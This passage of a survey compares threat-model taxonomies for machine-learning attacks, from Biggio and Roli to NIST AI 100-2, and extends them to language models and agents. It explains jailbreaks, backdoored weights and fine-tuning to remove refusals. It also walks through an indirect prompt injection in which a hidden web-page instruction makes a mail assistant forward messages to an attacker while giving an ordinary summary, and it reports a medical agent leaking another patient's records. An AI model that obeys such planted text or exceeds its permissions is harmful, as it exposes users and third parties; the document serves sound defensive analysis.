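Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want threat models to specify what the attacker knows about each component of the system and whether she can read or change it. They would drop the terms "white-box" and "black-box", since authors seldom make clear whether the box is the model or the whole system. They suggest describing knowledge of each component as perfect, limited or zero. Their scheme is close to Biggio and Roli's vector, but it covers the components of the system instead of those of the model.

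### Knowledge of the defence and the last move

Suppose again that the maker of the toy detector removes unused code before scoring an app. An attacker who doesn't know this fails, even if she has the formula and the training data. One who does know has her app call each library once, and it passes. Both attackers have the same θ unless we count the removal as part of the features or the algorithm, and Biggio and Roli's definitions leave open whether we should.

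Carlini and colleagues say that anyone testing a defence should assume the attacker knows it and should design attacks specifically for it. Researchers call these adaptive attacks. In such a test, the attacker moves last. A defender who instead uses existing attacks has effectively moved last himself, because he chose his defence knowing those attacks.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports getting around seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference. Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried such attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they argue that this kind of testing can't be automated. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues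 (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue for using adaptive attacks to test language-model defences. Attackers therefore need time and skill to use what they know about a defence, and the classifications leave out both.

Outside the laboratory, attackers and defenders keep responding to each other, so usually neither has the last move permanently. Berlin expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining a model every few months so that attacks prepared on the old version stop working. But defenders can respond only to attacks they notice, and an attacker may need only one success. Defenders also can't recall a model once people can download it, so the attacker does have the last move against that model.

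### Worst-case and realistic attackers

In the Twitter discussion with Berlin, Battista Biggio agreed that Sophos had good reason not to put altered inputs first. He said that he and his colleagues had never thought of getting past a complete antivirus product. They wanted to show that networks that learn from a program's raw bytes are much less secure than people assumed. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that both sides had a point but were thinking of different attackers. Companies worry about attacks that criminals can repeat thousands of times, while researchers often study a single subtle attack.

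Researchers can test a defence against an attacker with full knowledge without predicting that such an attacker will appear. Carlini and colleagues list defending against a real adversary as one of several reasons to measure robustness. Another is to measure progress, since altered inputs reveal a difference between how people and machines make decisions. That difference is worth knowing about even if nobody expects such an attack.

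Full knowledge is also more realistic than it sounds, because companies can't always keep their data and models secret. Raff and colleagues describe a face-recognition service whose badly configured web server let anyone download its training data and code. In another case, outsiders reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance, found the list of harmless programs it used to avoid false alarms, and added strings from that list to malware, which the product then let through. Cylance couldn't easily have kept the list secret, since it sold the product to home users. Raff and colleagues generally advise against robust models, but they make an exception for these two situations, in which a company's data has leaked or it has to give its model to people who might attack it.

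The right attacker to assume therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who claims that a defence works should test it against an attacker who knows how it works and chooses the attack after the defence is fixed, because a weaker test may only show that the tester didn't try hard enough. A company deciding how to spend its security budget should consider the likely attackers and their costs and profits, and may reasonably protect itself against blurred logos first. If a company publishes its model's weights, its likely attackers have the same knowledge as the worst-case attacker. A new attack is more worrying if it needs little knowledge and access, so its inventors should assume as weak an attacker as they can.

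Apruzzese and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows almost nothing but uses a highly sophisticated method may also be unrealistic, if she could get the same result more simply.

### Why language models make this harder

Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models has made it harder to define attacks, defend against them, and evaluate both attacks and defenses. With an image classifier, everyone can agree on whether it misclassified a cat as a dog. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards, and "harmful" has no formal definition. It is unclear, for example, whether asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence that the user typed should count as an attack.

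Researchers now often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to the attacker. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can also get a nearly perfect score while letting through the harmful answers that the judge misses.

The attacker's capability has grown as well. Rando and colleagues describe attackers who fine-tune a model or delete parts of it, which the older threat models for altered inputs didn't allow. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a language model doesn't care if retraining ruins the model for other purposes, whereas retraining an image classifier until it gets everything wrong would be pointless.

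With image classifiers, the strongest attacks came from optimisation with full access to the model. With language models, Rando and colleagues say, human experts writing attacks by hand still often do better than automated methods, partly because text comes in separate tokens that an attacker can't adjust smoothly. An attacker who knows all the model's parameters may therefore do less harm than a skilled one who knows none. If so, testing with full access no longer gives the defender even a rough idea of the worst case. No classification scheme so far includes skill.

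Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones, which are bound to be messier. Another objection is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because a model only has to refuse certain things, whatever the context. They reply to this second objection that an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. They accept studies of loosely defined attacks when the possible harm is clear and immediate, but want scientific work to concentrate on narrower problems that researchers can define exactly. They also want each paper to state which of these two purposes it serves.

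Some companies now protect their language models with several layers of defence and keep the details secret. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that this protects users, but outsiders can't test such a system properly. Providers also change their models without announcing it. If a published attack stops working, other researchers can't tell whether the provider has fixed the weakness or only blocked that one attack.

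## How NIST AI 100-2 classifies attackers on predictive AI

NIST's taxonomy is for anyone who designs, deploys, evaluates or governs AI systems, whereas the schemes described so far were written mainly for researchers. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues published it in March 2025 as *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Huang and colleagues' 2011 paper has the same title, so it is safer to refer to the NIST document by its number, AI 100-2.

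The taxonomy is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary, and its use is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues also describe defences against each class of attack, along with their limits, but deliberately do not cover how an organisation should decide whether to build or use a system given these attacks.

An earlier version of NIST AI 100-2 appeared in January 2024, according to a NIST bulletin. The 2025 edition seems to be the current one. NIST's web page for the document lists no successor, and the OECD's catalogue of initiatives, *Policy Navigator* (2026), still described it in May 2026. NIST has reported an error on one page of the document's index of attacks and intends to correct it in a future revision.

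None of the six authors wrote any of the earlier schemes, but two had worked on related studies. Alina Oprea of Northeastern University had worked with Biggio and Roli on Demontis and colleagues' study of transfer and on Cinà and colleagues' survey of poisoning. Hyrum Anderson of Cisco had co-written *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Vassilev and colleagues want to unify existing work. They name Biggio and Roli's scheme and FAIL as predecessors but don't cite either of Papernot and colleagues' classifications.

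### Learning stage and goals

Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to each input, as the toy detector does. NIST AI 100-2 classifies attacks on it by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning happens during training, while the model learns its parameters. Evasion and privacy attacks happen during deployment, when the model handles new data. Biggio and Roli make much the same distinction between causative influence, which affects training, and exploratory influence, which affects deployment.

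The line between training and deployment is less clear for systems that keep learning after release. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal as examples of real-world poisoning. In all three cases, the attackers sent poisoned data to a system already in use and relied on it to keep updating, so a defender who looked for poisoning only before release would have missed the attacks.

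The attacker's goal is one of three kinds of damage. An availability breakdown stops other users from getting timely and reliable access to the system. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce predictions that suit the attacker. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information, such as the training data or the model's weights and architecture. Huang and colleagues used the same three categories in 2011.

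Energy-latency attacks are a proper example of Barreno and colleagues' weakest class, exploratory availability attacks. The attacker needs only query access to send the model inputs that take far more energy and time to process than usual.

NIST AI 100-2 has no separate axis for specificity, or how targeted an attack is. For poisoning, it partly covers specificity under the attacker's goals, by classing indiscriminate damage as an availability attack and damage to a few chosen inputs as an integrity violation. Barreno and colleagues kept specificity separate, so they could also describe a spammer who poisons a filter to let through any of several variants of her spam.

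NIST AI 100-2 uses "targeted" in both of its older senses: an evasion attack is targeted if it aims for a chosen wrong answer, and a poisoning attack is targeted if it aims at chosen inputs. This is a surprising lapse in a document meant to standardise terms.

### Capabilities and knowledge

The taxonomy has six capabilities.

| Capability | Definition | On the toy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or modifying some of the training samples | She submits apps that the maker will train on |
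| Model control | Controlling the parameters, by inserting a trigger into the model or sending malicious updates in federated learning | She sets the map library's weight to −3.0 |
| Testing data control | Adding perturbations to inputs at deployment | She adds a library to her malware |
| Label limit | Having no control over the labels of training samples | The maker decides whether her apps are harmless |
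| Source code control | Modifying the learning algorithm's code, such as its random number generator or outside libraries | She changes the program that fits the weights |
| Query access | Submitting inputs and receiving labels or confidence scores | She submits apps and sees verdicts or scores |

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, without handing over their data.

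"Label limit" is an odd entry in the list of capabilities because it describes something the attacker can't do, so a longer list doesn't always mean a stronger attacker.

NIST AI 100-2 counts read-only access to the training data, code or parameters as knowledge, not as a capability. Biggio and Roli also separate the two, but Papernot and colleagues' survey treats reading the training data and changing it as steps on one scale.

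Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters. Their definition also covers adaptive attacks, so it includes knowledge of the defences, which Biggio and Roli's four components don't clearly cover.

A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, though she may be able to query it. Gray-box attackers fall between black-box and white-box attackers. One might know the architecture but not the parameters, and another might know the features and have data similar to the target's. NIST AI 100-2 mentions FAIL as a framework for classifying such attacks but doesn't adopt its dimensions.

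### Counterparts in the earlier schemes

Most of these categories have a counterpart in at least one earlier scheme, though often only a rough one.

| NIST category | Biggio and Roli | Papernot and colleagues | FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Causative influence | Training ranking (2018) | None |
| Deployment stage | Exploratory influence | Inference ranking (2018) | None |
| Availability breakdown | Availability violation | None among the 2015 goals | Success constraints, set for each attack |
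| Integrity violation | Integrity violation | All four 2015 goals | Success constraints, set for each attack |
| Privacy compromise | Privacy violation | None among the 2015 goals | Success constraints, set for each attack |
| Training data control | Causative influence, limited by Φ | Injection and modification | Leverage, plus a budget of samples |
| Model control | None | Logic corruption, in part | None |
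| Testing data control | Both kinds of influence, limited by Φ | Pipeline and model levels | Leverage |
| Label limit | None by name, but Φ could include it | None | None |
| Source code control | None | Logic corruption | None |
| Query access | None | Oracle attacker (2015) | Only a maximum number of queries |
| White-box | Perfect knowledge | Training data and architecture (2015) | Complete features, algorithm and instances |
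| Gray-box | Limited knowledge | Various levels, with no common name | Any mixture of partial knowledge |
| Black-box | Zero knowledge | Oracle and samples attackers (2015) | No fixed class |

The 2015 goals all concern a classifier's answers. Papernot and colleagues' later survey covers more, including the theft of models.

The knowledge rows don't show some disagreements about labels. NIST, like Biggio and Roli, calls an attacker who has the original training data but has never seen the model gray-box, while Papernot and colleagues' survey does not. But NIST calls an attacker who can only query an image classifier black-box, and Biggio and Roli call the same attacker gray-box.

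### Five attacks under the four schemes

The next table illustrates the differences with specific attackers. The attacker in the first row has downloaded a model but doesn't have its training data.

| Attack | NIST | Biggio and Roli | Papernot and colleagues | FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with known weights | Testing data control; white-box or gray-box | Exploratory; an unnamed combination, (D̂, X, f, w) | "Architecture" attacker in 2015; top of the inference ranking in 2018 | Features and algorithm known, instances missing |
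| Evasion through queries only | Query access; black-box | Exploratory; gray-box if she knows the features, otherwise black-box | Oracle attacker in 2015; model level in 2018 | Partial knowledge and a query budget |
| Poisoning without control of labels | Training data control with a label limit | Causative | Injection | Leverage and a budget of samples, but nothing on labels |
| Backdoor written into published weights | Model control | No answer | No exact level | No answer |
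| Model extraction | Query access; a privacy compromise | Exploratory; a privacy violation | Oracle attacker in 2015, but no matching goal | Her initial knowledge and a query budget |

#### Evasion with known weights

NIST AI 100-2 gives two classifications for an attacker who has downloaded a model but not its training data. Vassilev and colleagues include the training data in their general definition of white-box knowledge, and they give "the model and its parameters but not the training data" as an example of gray-box knowledge. In their chapter on evasion, however, a white-box attacker is one who knows the architecture and the parameters.

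The narrower requirement makes more sense because Vassilev and colleagues also describe white-box membership inference, in which the attacker tries to determine whether a record was in the training data. Under the general definition, the attacker would already know the training data.

#### Evasion through queries only

NIST AI 100-2 divides black-box evasion into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only its predicted labels. None of the earlier schemes makes this distinction, although Ilyas and colleagues showed how much it affects the number of queries an attack needs.

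A threat model needs to specify both the number of queries an attacker can make and the kind of answer the model returns. NIST's category leaves out the number, while FAIL has a query budget but no place for the kind of answer. Suya and colleagues found that even the best label-only attack usually failed with 10,000 queries, so Vassilev and colleagues' statement that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 can't be a general rule.

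NIST AI 100-2 also seems to misclassify a well-known attack. It says that Papernot and colleagues trained their 2016 surrogate models using "score-based queries", but the attacker in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* saw only labels.

#### Poisoning without control of labels

Only NIST has a category for this attacker. Researchers call the attacker's method clean-label poisoning. The attacker in the earlier example uses it when she submits harmless apps that send text messages and download code. If she could also choose the labels, she could submit her own malware marked "harmless" and wouldn't need to build anything new. Papernot and colleagues classify both versions as injection, and Biggio and Roli classify both as causative.

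Vassilev and colleagues report that clean-label backdoors, in which the attacker does not control the labels, typically require more poisoned samples than backdoors with label control. They also report that some techniques for removing poisoned data fail against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. A defender who tests data cleaning only on mislabeled samples may therefore overestimate how well it works.

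NIST AI 100-2 includes StingRay, the poisoning attack by Suciu and colleagues, among its examples and states that it requires control of a large fraction of the training set. This is hard to reconcile with their Android experiments, in which the attacker could add at most 0.5 percent.

#### A backdoor in published weights

Suppose the attacker downloads the toy detector, sets the weight of the map library to −3.0 and publishes the altered file. Under NIST's scheme she has model control, and her attack is model poisoning. The index of attacks has a separate entry for supply-chain model poisoning, where a victim gets a poisoned model from someone else.

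Neither Biggio and Roli's scheme nor FAIL covers this attacker. Logic corruption comes closer, but Papernot and colleagues define it as tampering with the learning algorithm, which she does not do.

NIST's learning stage is a poor fit for an attacker who edits a model file after training is over. NIST AI 100-2 defines poisoning as interference during training, yet it describes model poisoning as directly modifying the trained model. This attacker acts at the training stage only from the point of view of a victim who downloads the model instead of training one.

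#### Model extraction

All the schemes except FAIL cover some part of this attack, but they cover different parts. Biggio and Roli's scheme can represent the privacy violation and the replacement of ŵ with something closer to w, but not the attacker's use of queries to achieve them. The 2015 ranking includes the queries but not the theft, and NIST's taxonomy includes both. Vassilev and colleagues add that extraction is often only a step towards another attack, which the attacker may then carry out with white-box or gray-box knowledge. FAIL can describe what she knows at the start and how many queries she may make, but it has no dimension for an attack whose result is knowledge.

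Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that exact extraction is impossible and that even copying a model's behaviour perfectly is computationally prohibitive. This is too strong as a general claim, because an attacker who sees the toy detector's scores can copy it exactly. The result is better read as a warning that no efficient method works for every model.

### Control of things other than data

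NIST's list of attacker capabilities includes control over the model and source code as well as the data, an improvement on definitions that cover only data.

Papernot and colleagues' survey already included logic corruption, and NIST AI 100-2 adds a distinction between control of the model and control of the code. Suppose one attacker edits the toy detector's weights, while another changes the training program so that it always gives the map library a weight of −3.0. Retraining with clean code removes the edited weight, but retraining with the altered program produces the bad weight again. The maker therefore needs to check the finished file for the first attack and the training program for the second.

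A list also avoids the false orderings of a ranking, because it doesn't require a judgement about which asset is worth more. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker, who didn't fit the survey's training ranking, has source code control. An outside company that trains a customer's model may control the data, the parameters and the code at once.

The list still has gaps:

- Architectural backdoors, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, are malicious changes to the structure of a network. They need access to the model's design or its training environment, which is not quite control of either the parameters or the source code.
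- Some attackers extract a model by measuring the electromagnetic signals of the hardware it runs on. None of the six capabilities covers this, although the taxonomy includes the attack.
- An attacker who changes the toy detector's verdict on its way to the app store has no place in the list. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to the older taxonomies of computer security.

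The categories also don't specify how much of an asset the attacker controls. Model control covers both someone who can overwrite every parameter and someone who runs one of thousands of participants in federated learning. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks meant to ruin a federated model usually require control of a large percentage of the participants, and that most backdoors planted this way fade if the attacker's participants stop taking part. Training data control would likewise cover both an attack using 250 documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and one that alters 30 percent of a dataset.

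### Features and limits on changes

NIST's categories include less detail than the earlier schemes about which features the attacker knows, which she can change, and by how much. "Testing data control" means only that she can perturb inputs, so an attacker who can add at most one library to her app has the same capability as one who can add two. Biggio and Roli would give these attackers different manipulation sets.

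NIST AI 100-2 also gives the same classification to the two attackers from the section on FAIL, one who can't add the map library and one who doesn't know that it counts. Both are gray-box attackers with testing data control, so a defender can't tell from these labels which of them secrecy would stop.

Vassilev and colleagues discuss these limits outside the categories. They note that knowledge of the features matters in cybersecurity, finance and health care, where software often extracts features before training. They also cite Pierazzi and colleagues on the difficulty of turning altered features into a working program, and describe FENCE, an attack method that keeps related features of network traffic consistent. Attacks designed for images can produce impossible inputs when applied unchanged to such data. The classification itself doesn't require its users to state any of this.

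Papernot and colleagues' survey puts attackers who give the model its inputs directly at a different level from those who can only change the scene in front of a camera. In NIST's taxonomy, both have testing data control, and attacks with printed glasses or stickers on road signs appear under a subheading of white-box evasion. That placement fits the published experiments, but an attacker could also design the glasses or stickers by querying the model, without knowing its internals.

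Some of the real-world attacks in NIST AI 100-2 don't fit its definition of evasion. Vassilev and colleagues say that evasion attacks modify an input into one that resembles the original but gets a different prediction. They then cite attacks on ID.me, a face-recognition service that US states used to check people claiming unemployment benefits. ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or presented pictures and videos of someone else. A person who holds up someone else's photograph hasn't slightly altered an original input. Gilmer and colleagues' classes of permitted inputs describe this attacker better, because they are based on what an attacker may submit rather than how much she has changed an input.

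## What NIST AI 100-2 adds for generative AI

Generative AI produces text, images or other content instead of a label or a number. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on it separately from attacks on predictive AI, but under the same headings. They keep the goals of availability, integrity and privacy and add a fourth, misuse enablement. They also keep three of the six capabilities for predictive AI (training data control, model control and query access) and add resource control.

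An application gives a language model a single piece of text, called its context. The application's designer writes the first part, the system prompt, which tells the model what its job is. The user's request follows, and the application may add emails, documents or web pages it has fetched. The model has no separate channels for instructions and data, so it may follow an instruction that appears anywhere in the context. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

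| Attack | Who the attacker is | Capability she uses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain attack | A supplier of data or models | Training data control or model control | She publishes a model with a backdoor |
| Direct prompting attack | The main user | Query access | She gets the model to answer a request it should refuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | Resource control | She hides an instruction in a web page that someone else's assistant will read |
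| Fine-tuning circumvention | Anyone who can change the parameters | Model control | She retrains the model until it stops refusing |

### Supply-chain attacks

With generative AI, one organisation often collects the data, another trains the model and a third builds a product on it, and an attacker can interfere at each handover. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and replace its content before anyone downloads it. An attacker can also publish a model with a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that survived a customer's fine-tuning or further safety training.

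None of this requires a new capability. An attacker who buys the domain has training data control, one who publishes the model has model control, and Papernot and colleagues' trust model already covers which suppliers a defender can rely on. The index of attacks nevertheless lists "supply chain attacks" next to the four goals, although an attacker can use a supply chain to pursue any of them.

The January 2024 edition's chapter on supply chains also covered model files that run hidden code on the computer of whoever opens them. The 2025 edition drops that section and limits the chapter to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. It also replaces source code control with model control in its list of capabilities for generative AI. The narrower chapter makes the taxonomy more consistent, but a company that downloads a model still has to check the file for both hidden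 code and statistical attacks.

### Direct prompting attacks

The 2024 edition of NIST AI 100-2 used "direct prompt injection" for any attack that users make through their own text. The 2025 edition calls this whole class "direct prompting attacks" and reserves "direct prompt injection" for cases in which the user's instructions come after more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. Asking a forbidden question of a model that has no system prompt is therefore a direct prompting attack but not a direct prompt injection.

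In a direct attack, the user may want forbidden output or private information from the context. The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 adds a third goal, integrity, for users who manipulate the tools an agent can call. It also reports that a few fixed queries were enough to extract more than 60 percent of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The 2024 edition reported this result for all combinations.

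Some direct attacks use search methods like those used to evade classifiers. An attacker can optimise a string of text on a model with public weights and then try it on a closed model. Biggio and Roli's surrogate-learner case already covers this attacker.

NIST AI 100-2 defines query access in more detail for generative AI than for predictive AI. Vassilev and colleagues note that this access varies with how much the customer can control the output, for example by making particular tokens more likely, and with whether the service returns log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues used both features to recover the last layer of OpenAI's models.

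### Whether misuse is a separate goal

NIST AI 100-2 defines misuse enablement as deliberately getting around technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. A jailbreak is the usual example. The definition does not cover the attacker's purpose for the output, because the same techniques work for many kinds of misuse.

A jailbreak looks like an integrity violation under another name. If a provider intends a model to refuse certain requests, a jailbroken model performs badly at its intended task. Barreno and colleagues' classification also makes a jailbreak an integrity violation if we treat the model's refusals as the output of a classifier that sorts requests into acceptable and forbidden. A jailbreak is then a false negative, a hostile input that the classifier wrongly accepts.

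NIST itself has had trouble drawing this boundary. The 2024 edition called the fourth goal "abuse" and defined it as repurposing a system's intended use for the attacker's objectives, which is true of most attacks. One of its examples was an email that makes an assistant send similar emails to the user's contacts, an attack that the 2025 edition lists under integrity. The 2024 edition also listed false summaries of documents under both abuse and integrity.

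The 2025 definition is narrower because it applies only when someone gets around a restriction. Using an unrestricted model to write propaganda counts as abuse under the old definition but not as enabling misuse under the new one.

A separate category for misuse is still useful because misuse differs from other integrity violations in who wants the output and whether it has to be correct. If a web page tricks an assistant into giving a false summary, the user is harmed by relying on it. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and needs the output to be correct, since malware that doesn't run is useless to her. The people she harms may never have used the system.

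Misuse needs its own defences and tests. Vassilev and colleagues suggest removing harmful material from the training data, making the model "unlearn" it, and watermarking the model's output. These measures can reduce the damage from a successful jailbreak, but they would do little against a false summary. A test for misuse has to check whether the answer would actually help the attacker, and Rando and colleagues complain that many automated judges don't check this.

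The new goal, misuse, also covers a customer who fine-tunes her own copy of a model until it stops refusing requests. The earlier schemes had no category for this attacker. NIST calls her attack fine-tuning circumvention, which combines model control with misuse. Model control here includes changing parameters through a public fine-tuning service, even if the customer never sees them.

The index has no entry for fine-tuning circumvention and lists only prompt injection under misuse. In his slides on the 2025 edition, Vassilev presents the index as a basis for products that check compliance, but a product built on the index alone would miss fine-tuning circumvention.

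### Resource control as partial leverage

Both editions of NIST AI 100-2 define resource control as the ability to modify documents, web pages or other resources that a model will read while it is in use. The attacker doesn't need an account with the application, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that the person harmed is often the application's main user.

FAIL can describe much of this. Suppose an assistant's input has four parts: the system prompt, the user's request, a web page and the user's mail. The attacker wrote the page, so the writable set W contains only the page. She is much like the attacker on the toy detector who can add the advertising library but not the map library. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, defines its attacker in the same way, as someone who can influence retrieved content and tool outputs but can't edit the system prompt. In the benchmark, the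 user's request is harmless.

Suciu and colleagues had already studied an attacker who could write part of what a system reads, but only by posting tweets.

An attacker who controls one part of a language model's input can also change how the model treats the rest. In the toy detector, the advertising library can only lower the score by 1.5 and can't change what the other features mean. A language model, however, may treat text on a web page as a new request and neglect the one the user made. W still contains only the page, but it doesn't show that the page can replace the user's request.

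The translation into FAIL also leaves out the user's role. FAIL's evasion attacker prepares an input and submits it herself. With indirect injection, a user unknowingly starts the attack, at a time and with a request that the attacker may not be able to predict. Papernot and colleagues' trust model comes closer, since it separates consumers from outsiders who can influence a system's inputs.

Finally, a language model with tools can do harm by acting, whereas a classifier's mistake is a wrong label. In *AgentSecBench*, an attack succeeds if the model reveals protected text, produces a specified override signal or selects a forbidden action. Only the override signal resembles a wrong label. In a real product, the harm from the other two would depend on what the model can read and what it is allowed to do.

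### An assistant with access to mail

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the assistant can also read and send his mail. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker publishes a page with an instruction that visitors can't see but that is part of the page's text.
2. The user, who has never heard of her, asks for a summary.
3. The assistant fetches the page and puts its text into the context, after the system prompt and the request.
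4. The model follows the hidden instruction and uses its mail tool to find certain messages.
5. It forwards them to an address that the attacker controls, then gives the user an ordinary summary.

The model's parameters haven't changed, and the summary may be accurate. A test that compares the summary with the page would find nothing wrong.

| Scheme | Classification | What stays unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
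| Barreno and colleagues, with the privacy category added in 2011 | Exploratory, privacy, indiscriminate if any visitor will do | Her knowledge, the user's role, the assistant's permissions |
| Biggio and Roli | Exploratory, a privacy violation; Φ contains the versions of the page she could publish | The user's role, his request, the permissions |
| Papernot and colleagues (2018) | Pipeline level; an outsider | The permissions, and that the harm comes from an action |
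| FAIL | Only the page is writable | The user's role, the permissions, the action |
| NIST, generative AI | Resource control, indirect prompt injection, privacy compromise | The permissions, and what she knows of the request |

NIST's classification fits best because it classes the attacker as a third party and has an index entry for compromising connected resources, which covers the mailbox. But suppose we keep the same page and model and change only what the assistant is allowed to do.

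| What the assistant may do | What the hidden instruction could cause |
|---|---|
| Read the page and answer | A false summary |
| Also read mail, but not send it | A link in the answer that contains text from the mail, which reaches the attacker if the user follows it |
| Also send mail | Stolen mail, or copies of the attack sent to the user's contacts |
| Send mail only with the user's approval | The same, if he approves without reading closely |

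In every row, the attacker has resource control and the same writable set. NIST's attacker goals reflect part of the difference between the rows, since a false summary violates integrity and stolen mail violates privacy. But the classification doesn't identify the permission that made the theft possible, so a defender can't use it to decide which permission to remove.

Permission to display images is easy to overlook, but Vassilev and colleagues mention that attackers may be able to use it to get data out. If the application loads an image from a web address that contains the stolen text, the attacker's server receives the text without the user clicking anything. The assistant in the second row would then leak mail without permission to send any.

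An assistant's permissions describe the target, but they belong in a classification of attackers because a threat model has to state what the attacker can do, and in this attack she acts through the assistant. An attacker who can't open the user's mailbox herself can have the assistant open it if it has permission to. The manipulation set Φ similarly depends on the target, since a malware author's options depend on what the detector's maker removes before scoring an app.

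### How the two editions treat agents

An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out actions such as function calls based on the output, and includes the results in the next prompt. The 2024 edition covered agents, plugins and functions together in one of five items on a list of common practices. The 2025 edition has a short section on agents and describes AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack an agent through the data its tools return.

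NIST AI 100-2 lists agents among its main updates but adds no new attacker goal or capability for them. Its new section on agents explains that they are open to many of the attacks already described, and that their tools add risks such as running an attacker's code or sending out data. It also notes that security research specifically on agents was still at an early stage.

NIST AI 100-2 discusses permissions under defences. Because no current defence fully stops indirect prompt injection, it suggests designing applications on the assumption that these attacks will sometimes work. A designer might use several models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted data only through a narrow interface. A company that follows this advice has to list what each model may read and do, but NIST's classification of attackers has no category for that information.

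*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), which covers 78 papers on attacks and defences, finds that attack research has gradually shifted from white-box attacks on models without tools to black-box attacks on agents. If most attackers in new papers are black-box, that label does little to distinguish them.

### When the attacker is a user and the victim is another

NIST calls an attack direct if the attacker is the main user and indirect if the attacker is a third party. This distinction doesn't always determine whether an attack serves misuse or harms another person. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest on an online platform, the Gray Swan Arena, in which people competed for money to make AI agents break their rules. In one direct attack from the paper, a user of a medical assistant persuades it over several turns to call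 a tool it shouldn't have called and to disclose another patient's records.

This is a direct attack by NIST's definition, since the attacker is the user and needs only query access. But the victim is someone else, and the attack works because the assistant can open records that the attacker can't. If the assistant could have opened only the current patient's records, the same conversation would have revealed nothing about anyone else. A direct attack can therefore harm a third party and exploit permissions the attacker lacks, just as an attack through resource control can, though one successful attack can't show how common such cases are.

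Memory makes it even harder to separate the main user from a third party. Some agents store notes from one conversation and use them in later ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) studies an ordinary user who can't read or write the memory directly. She sends queries, limited only by the service's rate limits, until the agent stores a harmful record, which then influences its answers to another user. She is the main user when she plants the record, but a third party when it affects the other user's answers. NIST would probably assign her query access, because its glossary restricts resource control to external resources and an agent's own memory is arguably internal.

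### Proposals for further axes

Several papers from 2026 describe attackers on agents by properties that NIST's categories leave out. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) sorts them by the channel they control: the user's task, external content, the agent's memory, or a skill (a component supplied to the agent). None of these attackers can change the model's parameters or the software that runs the agent. For memory attacks, the paper's evaluation starts with memory that is already contaminated, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to contaminate.

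*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) proposes rating an attacker's access to the model separately from her knowledge of the user's task. A single-task attacker knows exactly what the user will ask, along with details such as file names or recipients' addresses, and can tailor her text to them. A task-universal attacker has to write text that works whatever the user asks. In the mail example, the single-task attacker knows that the user will request a summary and perhaps whose messages are in his mailbox.

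The two ratings are independent. An attacker may have all the model's weights but no idea what the user will ask, or may have only query access but work beside the user and know what they are likely to ask. Biggio and Roli's vector θ doesn't include this knowledge of the user, because its four components all describe how the model was made. θ was enough for the toy detector because the attacker chose the app herself and had no user input to predict.

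*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) comes closest to including an axis for permissions. Its three axes are what the attacker observes, how far she controls the model, and what she can inject. On the observation axis, one attacker sees the agent's permitted calls to certain tools, in order and with their contents, and a stronger one also sees when each step happens. On the injection axis, the weakest version of the attack replaces the agent's next step with a single call of the attacker's choice. In another version, she injects a whole program, and the deployment determines whether the program can write to the agent's memory or runs in a sandbox that discards its writes. Another design keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work and lets a second, quarantined model answer questions about that text.

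On the second axis, the paper assumes that the model may follow any instruction it has read and use everything in its memory, including secrets. Data that an injection could fetch through a tool counts as in memory from the start, so the user's whole mailbox would count as exposed to the model even if the assistant hadn't opened any messages.

The assumption that the model may obey any text is a worst case, as full knowledge is for image classifiers, but it also assumes that the attacker needs no skill. The possible damage then depends on what the agent can reach and which calls the deployment allows. A defender can assess that damage without guessing how the attacker will phrase her instruction.

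The assumption applies equally to a model that obeys half of the hidden instructions it encounters and one that obeys one in a million, so a company choosing between two models for the same assistant would still need to test them with actual attacks.

Researchers haven't settled on one set of axes. The proposals described here record different things, and new taxonomies keep appearing, including *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026). A classification could combine the channel, the attacker's knowledge of the task and what she observes with a list of permissions: which data the agent can read, which actions it can take, where the results can go and which steps need a person's approval. For the assistant in the example, the list would include reading untrusted pages, reading private mail and sending messages out. Removing any one of these permissions would stop hidden text on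 a web page from getting mail forwarded to the attacker.
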